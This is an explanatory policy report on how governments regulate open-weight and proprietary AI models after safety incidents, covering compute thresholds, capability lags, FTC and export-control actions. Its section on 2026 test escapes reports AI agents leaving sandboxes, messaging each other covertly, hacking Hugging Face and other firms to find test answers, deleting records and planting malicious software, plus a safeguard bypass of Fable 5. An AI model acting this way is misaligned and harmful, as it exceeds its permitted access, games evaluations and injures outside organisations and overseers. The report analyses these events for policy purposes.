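# Regulating open-weight and proprietary AI models after safety incidents

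## Open-weight and proprietary models, and what a regulator can act on

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A proprietary, or closed, model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. A safety incident is an event in which a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, through its own behaviour or through misuse. Governments have applied safety rules to both kinds of model and have had to decide what to do with each after an incident. Their options depend heavily on who still holds the model's weights.

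The matter became more pressing in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed large jumps in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published that July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes these jumps as some of the largest AISI had observed since it began testing. Open-weight models have followed some months behind.

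### Weights, licences and degrees of openness

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) regard weights as particularly significant for governance because people who have them can adapt a model to their own purposes. They do so by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further to change its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without the developer's knowledge.

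Developers release AI models to different degrees. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues models, listed Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased in May 2026. GPT-5.5 was on sale through an interface, and some developers also sell fine-tuning this way while keeping the weights on their servers. Users can download Google's Gemma 4 under terms that restrict its use, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without such restrictions. Some developers release everything needed to rebuild a model, as a public consortium in Switzerland did with its weights, data and training code.

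Only the most open releases fit the older meaning of "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has issued a definition for AI that also requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that provided the information this definition requires. Nearly all the models that newspapers call open-source are therefore more accurately called "open-weight".

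A model's licence is separate from its files. A licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's terms may not discriminate between fields of use, so it cannot forbid uses such as weapons work. Developers who want such a ban write an acceptable use policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, and found that 85% had an explicit licence and 21% had an acceptable use policy. They argue that when a developer pairs such a policy with a permissive licence like Apache 2.0, the licence often overrides it. Even a clear prohibition may have little effect. Meta's licence ruled out military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of its models for Chinese military purposes.

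A model's abilities can also spread without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, so rivals could train their own models on the answers a closed model gives the public. Some distillation is legitimate. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that closed developers sell distillation rights to American makers of open-weight models. But developers rarely disclose distillation in any standard form, as Chae and colleagues point out, and a business that adopts a model may be unable to tell whose safety training the model has inherited.

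### One incident, followed through both kinds of model

Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computer network, and the hospital discovers the intrusion a week later. If the model is closed, every request passed through servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Automated monitoring may already have flagged the account, and if it didn't, the records may still connect the account to the attack once the police ask. The developer can suspend the customer, tighten its filters for everyone that afternoon and, if the flaw is bad enough, take the model offline. These measures can fail because monitoring misses things and a banned customer can open another account, but a regulator still knows which company to contact.

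Now suppose that the criminal downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on a private machine. The developer did not see what the criminal did with the model and has no account to close. The developer trained safeguards into the model, such as refusals of harmful requests, but a person who has the weights can remove those safeguards.

| Response | Closed model | Privately run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
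| Detect the misuse | The developer, from requests and account records | The victim, the police or a security firm, from traces of the attack |
| Suspend the account | The developer or its cloud partner | Nobody, as no account exists |
| Repair the safeguards | The developer, for all users at once | The developer, but only for people who choose to install the new version |
| Withdraw the model | The developer | Nobody; the developer and download sites can only stop offering new copies |
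| Notify users | The developer, through their accounts | The developer, by public notice, without knowing who holds copies |

The right-hand column describes the extreme case. Many people use open-weight models on rented machines, and Epoch AI tested several through cloud hosts, including Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks. These hosts have their customers' payment details and can usually see some of the traffic. They can suspend an account much as a closed developer can, though the customer may then move to another host or to a private machine.

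A regulator can still reach several actors after a model's weights are published, each with a different kind of control over the model. It can hold the developer responsible for what it did before publication, if the developer has staff or business in the regulator's country. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A regulator that wants such a delay has to ask for it before the weights are uploaded.

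The download site can take a model's page down, but this only stops new copies from that site. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, many of them altered versions of other models, so finding every descendant of a dangerous model would be a large job. A regulator can more easily act against a business that builds a product on a downloaded model. The business chose the model and can add its own filters, and Gomes notes that it can be liable under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive for a model it deploys in modified form. The last party is the end user, who committed the crime in the hospital example and whom the police must first identify.

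People value open weights for much the same reasons that make them hard to control. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. AISI lists these among the benefits, along with safety research that needs the weights. Gomes argues that restricting access may push users towards informal channels and foreign suppliers, where oversight is even weaker. Gomes also notes that fine-tuning can undo safeguards on closed models if their developers sell it, so closed models are not simply safer than open ones. However, a developer that sells fine-tuning can still inspect or refuse a job, which is impossible once the weights are published.

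### The legal tools

Governments have drawn on seven kinds of law in dealing with these models:

- Pre-release testing is the examination of a model for dangerous capabilities before customers or the public get it.
- Incident reporting obliges a company to tell an authority about serious harm, and under some rules about near misses.
- Consumer protection law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include false assurances about safety.
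- Liability law makes a company compensate people whom its product or its carelessness has injured.
- Export control requires a government's permission before certain technology passes to foreign countries or foreign nationals.
- Procurement rules settle what public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, may buy and use.
- Criminal law punishes the person who breaks into a network or makes an illegal image, whatever the tool.

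Publishing a model's weights weakens some of these tools more than others. Testing and export controls are most effective while the developer still holds the only copy. Criminal law and procurement rules remain almost as effective after the weights are public, because they apply to people and institutions.

### Training-compute thresholds

A government that regulates only the most capable models (frontier models) needs a way to identify them. Several laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law sets it at 10^26. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities.

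The usual estimate is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Parameters are, in practice, the weights. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the weights. The word "active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

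DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model from December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the European figure and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. To reach 10^25 with the same design, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion tokens. The formula covers only the main training run. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, can add a good deal of computation. Epoch AI's estimates also put several later open models below the European line, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10^24 and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. But Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, is above the line, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations as reported by Meta.

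Training compute becomes a poorer measure of danger over time. According to the same catalogue, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, five times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's index of general capability, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122. A threshold of 10^25 operations would therefore cover only the weaker model. Distillation widens the discrepancy because it lets a developer draw on abilities that somebody else paid to train. For open weights, Gomes also objects that a rule based on the scale of training does not cover the modifications that pose the greatest safety risks, because they take negligible computing power.

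### How far open models trail closed ones

Restricting a proprietary model holds a capability back only until an open-weight model matches it, so the lag between the two matters to a regulator. In July 2026, AISI estimated that lag at four to seven months for cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI estimated the gap by matching each open model with the closed model that performed about equally well, then counting the months between their release dates. One sort of test was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which ranged in difficulty from work for a technically trained novice to work for an expert with ten years' experience. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The other was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would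 take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer such networks than tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap.

Other measurements are broadly similar, though they vary a good deal. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier on a broad suite of tests. On AISI's cyber tasks, the same model was five months behind. In July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of "The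 Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, gives that figure for GLM-5.3, based on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

The newest result is in AISI's December paper, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June. The paper concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held". But by autumn, models available for download had skills that only closed models had in early summer.

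The gap looks shorter on general ability. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the lag of about three months that its *Open-weight models* gives for October 2025, so the common claim that the gap is closing does not hold on every measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open model's score on 3 December and counted back to the day a proprietary model first reached it. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. All these figures compare publicly available models, and companies may have had equally strong ones in private for some time before release.

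### Moats, and two uses of national security

A regulatory moat is a competitive advantage that established firms gain from rules their rivals cannot meet as easily. It can be unintentional. If a law required every developer to be able to withdraw its model within a day, a closed service could comply at very little cost, but no developer of open-weight models could comply at all. A high compute threshold has the opposite effect because it exempts smaller developers. Regulatory capture is the stronger claim that the regulated firms shaped the rules for their own benefit. Critics of AI safety rules often make both accusations together, but showing a moat requires evidence of a rule's effect on competitors, while showing capture requires evidence of who influenced the rule and how.

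"National security" can also be grounds for an exemption or for a restriction. An exemption frees defence or intelligence work from a rule that otherwise applies, so an army may use a model without the checks a hospital would face. A restriction stops a company from exporting a model or bars a government's own agencies from using a foreign one. A government may apply both to a single model, using it for intelligence work while forbidding its sale abroad.

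## The 2026 test escapes and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In 2026, closed AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Developers run such tests to learn how dangerous a model is, usually before they sell it. In the usual exercise, called "capture the flag", a model must break into an invented company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers switch off the filters that block hacking requests in the commercial product, to measure what the model can do without them. Isolating the test machines from the internet is then the main protection for outsiders, and in most of these cases it failed.

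### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The first case to become public began inside OpenAI in May. Agents, copies of a model that work on tasks on their own, found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, neither of which their tests allowed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know its significance. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were on the internet again. Two days later, some of them began breaking into Hugging Face to find answers to a test they could not solve. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some used its commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

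Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, nine days after the agents turned to Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion on 20 July and had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July. The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They had also copied private test material into a public dataset. None of this raised their test scores. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. In late July OpenAI (2026) added that the models had used other people's accounts on four further services, and that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model.

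In August OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more incidents, both at outside testers. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several developers, had told OpenAI on 29 July that a model had broken into a real website with the same name as an invented target. The other incident was at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions had no known effect on outside systems, and the rest involved another developer's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing.

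### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the oldest from April. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review and notified Irregular, which had built the tests, and the three victims on 27 July. It reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. The test machines should have been offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left them connected to the internet.

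Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on a public download site, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's network. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

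Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit evaluation group that had agreed to investigate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, and no one at Anthropic had noticed until then. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude appeared to believe that everything it reached was part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that its models had discounted considerable evidence against this, and that Mythos 5 had been reckless. In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic admitted that it had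 found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release.

### Meta, Google and the open-weight Kimi K3

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to CTV News, Meta's explanation was again that Irregular had left an internet connection open by mistake. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had been on sale since 9 July. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it altered the victim's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Two days after the disclosure, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a letter asking when it had detected the intrusion, when it had told the victim and whether it had told any federal agency. Meta's early statements therefore did not make clear how long it took to discover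 the intrusion.

According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google confirmed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests. Irregular's tests therefore produced incidents at all four developers. The number of developers involved overstates the number of independent failures, although in the Hugging Face case OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own systems.

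Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model in this series. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing it in August when the model connected to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and looked up the answers. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over who was at fault. Frontier Security had built its test with free software from the AI Security Institute and said it had not meant to allow internet access. The institute replied that users are responsible for configuring the software, and called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible".

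Kimi K3 did not break into anyone's systems; it only used an open connection to cheat. Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2026), that the model was "a very good hacking model" because it lacked guardrails, but the test is weak evidence for that. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) makes the stronger point that anyone could already download Kimi K3, whereas the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards when they misbehaved.

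### The Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law and, with the Justice Department, competition law. It opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covered METR, the group then looking into Anthropic's incidents.

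On 14 October the Commission sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. These work like subpoenas in a civil case. A company can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw a demand, and the Commission needs a federal court to enforce one against a company that refuses. Each demand was more than 50 pages long. They asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the Commission was looking for possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On the same day eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer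 protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

On 26 October, the Commission expanded its investigation by demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that people at other AI companies, whom the Commission did not name, received similar demands. Anthropic, which was offering shares to the public at the time, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models, and that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The demands are the latest publicly known step in the continuing investigation. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

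### Whether a test accident is unfair or deceptive

The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning likely to affect what customers choose to buy or do. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

An escape during a private test is not deceptive by itself, because it involves no claim to anybody. The Commission would have to compare the escape with what the company was telling its customers, which probably explains why it asked for marketing materials together with incident records. If a developer advertised that it tested its models in sealed environments while its own staff knew that models were getting out, the advertisement could be deceptive even if the marketing department knew nothing about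 the escapes. OpenAI's account contains part of such a case, since one of its teams saw forbidden internet access in late May. The case would still need a specific statement to customers that the team's knowledge contradicted. Anthropic's revised explanation would be a weak basis for a charge, because the company presented its July account as its current understanding and corrected it within weeks. It would also be hard to show that the original wording influenced many purchases.

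Unfairness does not depend on what a company has said, and Congress has written its three elements into the statute:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Injury is the hardest of these to prove here. The direct victims were organisations, and although the Commission has treated small businesses as consumers, a large technology company is harder to classify as one. The user data that Opus 4.7 downloaded may have belonged to ordinary people, but Anthropic has not reported that any of them lost money. The Commission could instead argue that further tests run in the same way were likely to cause injury, since a model that attacks the wrong company by mistake could as easily attack a hospital.

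The other two elements fit better. People whose records are in someone else's database cannot avoid an AI developer's accident. Safety testing benefits the public, but the Commission could object to careless testing without objecting to testing itself. Anthropic's July report supports that argument because it lists precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. Neither is expensive for a company that trains frontier models.

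Courts have allowed the Commission to apply the unfairness test to poor computer security. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let it sue a hotel group whose weak defences allowed hackers to steal customers' card details. But in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order to maintain "reasonable" security because it was too vague to enforce. An order against OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore need to list specific measures, such as disconnecting test machines from the internet or notifying victims within a fixed time. The Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this part of the Act, but it can impose such an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

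### The same powers against an open-weight developer

The rule on deception applies equally to companies that publish their weights and companies that don't. The Commission could act if a company falsely advertised that nobody could remove its model's safeguards or that outside experts had tested the model. It has little basis for a deception case against a developer that makes no such claims, and the Act mostly does not cover genuine nonprofits, some of which publish models. A foreign company can fall under the Act if it causes foreseeable injury in the United States, but the Commission would struggle to enforce an order against Moonshot in Beijing.

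To treat the release itself as unfair, the Commission would have to hold the developer responsible for what other people did with the model. *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) supports that approach. In that case, an appeals court held a company responsible for unfair practices because its website let people issue cheques without adequately verifying who owned the accounts, and fraudsters used it to take strangers' money. In December 2025, however, the Commission set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, after deciding that its original complaint did not establish a violation. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Commission, had opposed that case when the agency first brought it. An open-weight developer could also cite the benefits of release, which the third element of the test requires the Commission to weigh.

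The greatest difference is in the remedy. The Commission has sometimes made companies destroy models. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage business that had misled users about facial recognition, to delete the models it had trained on their pictures. Everalbum could comply because it controlled those models. An open-weight developer could delete its own copy, but the order would not bind people who had already downloaded the weights.

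MacCarthy argues that this problem is smaller than it looks. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these companies. Such a ban would keep a dangerous model out of most businesses, but MacCarthy's version would follow from a mandatory system of safety reviews that does not exist. The Commission can act only case by case, against companies that have themselves acted unfairly or deceptively.

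### Computer-crime law

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose models had carried it out. The case would have been simple if an OpenAI employee had done the same things on purpose, but OpenAI's staff authorised attacks on test targets only. Criminal law can attribute an employee's intention to a company, but a model is not an employee, so prosecutors would need to find a person who meant the outside access to happen. Continuing the tests after seeing models get out might be careless or even reckless, but the statute requires the entry itself to be intentional. Some of its offences accept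 recklessness, but only for the damage that follows.

Victims can sue under the same Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They also need to show that the access was intentional, and the Act expressly bars suits over the negligent design of software. Intent is easy to establish for a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and attacks a hospital. It is far harder to establish for the model's developer, who would be guilty of helping only if it had meant to assist the crime, and publishing a general-purpose model for everyone falls far short of showing that intent.

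### Negligence and product liability

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused its loss, but does not have to prove intent. Hugging Face would have unusually good evidence against OpenAI because OpenAI has published a dated account of what went wrong. In a case over Irregular's tests, a court might have to divide the blame between the developer and its contractor. Many states also do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating a break-in and rebuilding servers.

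When a criminal uses an open-weight model to harm someone, courts sometimes treat the deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between the developer and the harm, but less readily when the crime was foreseeable. The victim also has to show which model the attacker used. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could identify the model from its records, but the records of a privately run model may exist only on the attacker's machine.

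Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims over a chatbot proceed, but the ruling was preliminary and the chatbot was a closed service. Open weights raise a further problem because users can alter them. Under the traditional American rule, a seller is liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change", and a person who removes a model's refusals has arguably changed it substantially.

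In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer was not liable for a worker's injury because the factory had cut a hole in the moulding machine's safety guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that a manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn people about the danger of removing a guard. If courts reasoned about AI models in the same way, a developer could avoid liability for a stranger's alteration but still have to warn users what the alteration does. A victim would argue that the original design was defective because the safeguards were so easy to remove. MacCarthy notes that removing them can take minutes, which at least makes the alteration foreseeable.

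The law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote on 30 July 2026 that there was "currently no precedent" on whether releasing an open-weight model that later enables a large attack is negligent. The firm was writing a short summary of the law and did not claim to have surveyed every American court, so a lower court may have considered the question. Even so, open-weight developers have no settled body of rulings to help them predict their liability.

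### What the incidents imply for open and closed release

Mishcon de Reya concludes from the Hugging Face case that keeping weights closed prevented nothing. The attack came from a leading company's own closed models, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. The firm adds that the defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was using open models in its investigation when the two companies made contact, so open weights were useful to the victim.

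However, the incidents are weaker evidence about whether to publish weights than this suggests. Keeping weights closed restricts what outsiders can do with a model, but it doesn't prevent the developer's own mistakes. A company that plans to publish its weights also has to test the model first, and the model could escape in the same way. The incidents are better evidence against rules that apply only once a model goes on sale, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never going to be sold.

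Defenders of closed models can point out that the responsible companies were identified, questioned and made to change their practices. Much of this depended on the companies holding the weights. OpenAI could shut down its research model, and Anthropic could search millions of records for further cases. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would rely on the same kind of control by requiring large developers to have a technical means of throttling their models.

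Detection went less well. One of Anthropic's cases went undetected for about seven months, and Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. The open model was also easier for outsiders to examine. Frontier Security tested Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, while METR needed an agreement with Anthropic to examine Claude's records.

The FTC's ability to question a company depends as much on where the company is as on whether its model is open. The FTC can demand documents from Meta whether or not Meta publishes a model's weights, but it would have difficulty with a company that ran a closed model entirely from China. According to MacCarthy, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the model that broke into another company's systems. If a similar fault appeared in that version after its release, the Commission could still summon the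 same executives.

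## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In one evening in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to put two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of its kind. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, has spent months collecting documents about the test escapes.

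### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block apparent requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive security programme. Anyone who completely bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

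Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

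The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models unless Anthropic obtained a licence. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Within hours it had disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, while its older models stayed available. Ten days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the government for using "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had" instead of that system.

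### Two accounts of the risk

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly defended the order. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) summarises his defence and Anthropic's reply. A senior official gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and an unnamed source close to Anthropic disputed it in the same article. Anthropic gave its position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

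| Point in dispute | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass achieved | It opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model and made a cyber weapon operable | It revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known |
| Who found it | Amazon and five other companies | Amazon, whose report described one narrow technique |
| Response to the first warning | Anthropic brushed it off and would neither fix Fable 5 nor withdraw it | Officials gave no details, asked for withdrawal within 90 minutes, and met no refusal to fix anything |
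| Whether an order was justified | It was a last resort against a company that put its product before safety | The same standard would halt new releases by every frontier developer |

Anthropic's technical claim is easier to check because the company named the models it used for comparison. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. These comparisons suggest that what Amazon obtained was not very dangerous. The government's account implies that a more determined attacker could have got further with the same technique. The comparisons don't rule this out, but officials have given no example of it in their public remarks. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce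 Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

Independent security researchers mostly objected to the standard the order seemed to set. AI Village, which has organised public attempts to break AI models at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft an open letter against the order on 14 June. The group's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that determined attackers can get past a model's safeguards, but describes this as a limitation of all large language models. The group also argues that the shutdown harmed defenders, because many volunteers who maintain widely used software rely on AI to fix flaws before criminals exploit them, and many of those volunteers are not Americans.

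### The terms on which access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). An annex listed the partners, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, the model with the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that this followed a review of the national security concerns. Anthropic restored public access the next day, 1 July.

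In return, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often, and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered officials staff and computing power for testing.

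Commentators disagree about why the government lifted the order. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, attributes the reversal to the difficulty of restricting one company while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But the government may have got what it wanted, since Anthropic repaired the weakness and accepted closer supervision. Officials obtained similar caution from OpenAI without an order by asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that the United States has no standard process for judging such risks and no proportionate remedies, so it must choose between emergency orders and private pressure.

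### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. Legion had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its products, partly with developers working in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. Legion argues in its complaint that the order goes beyond what the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

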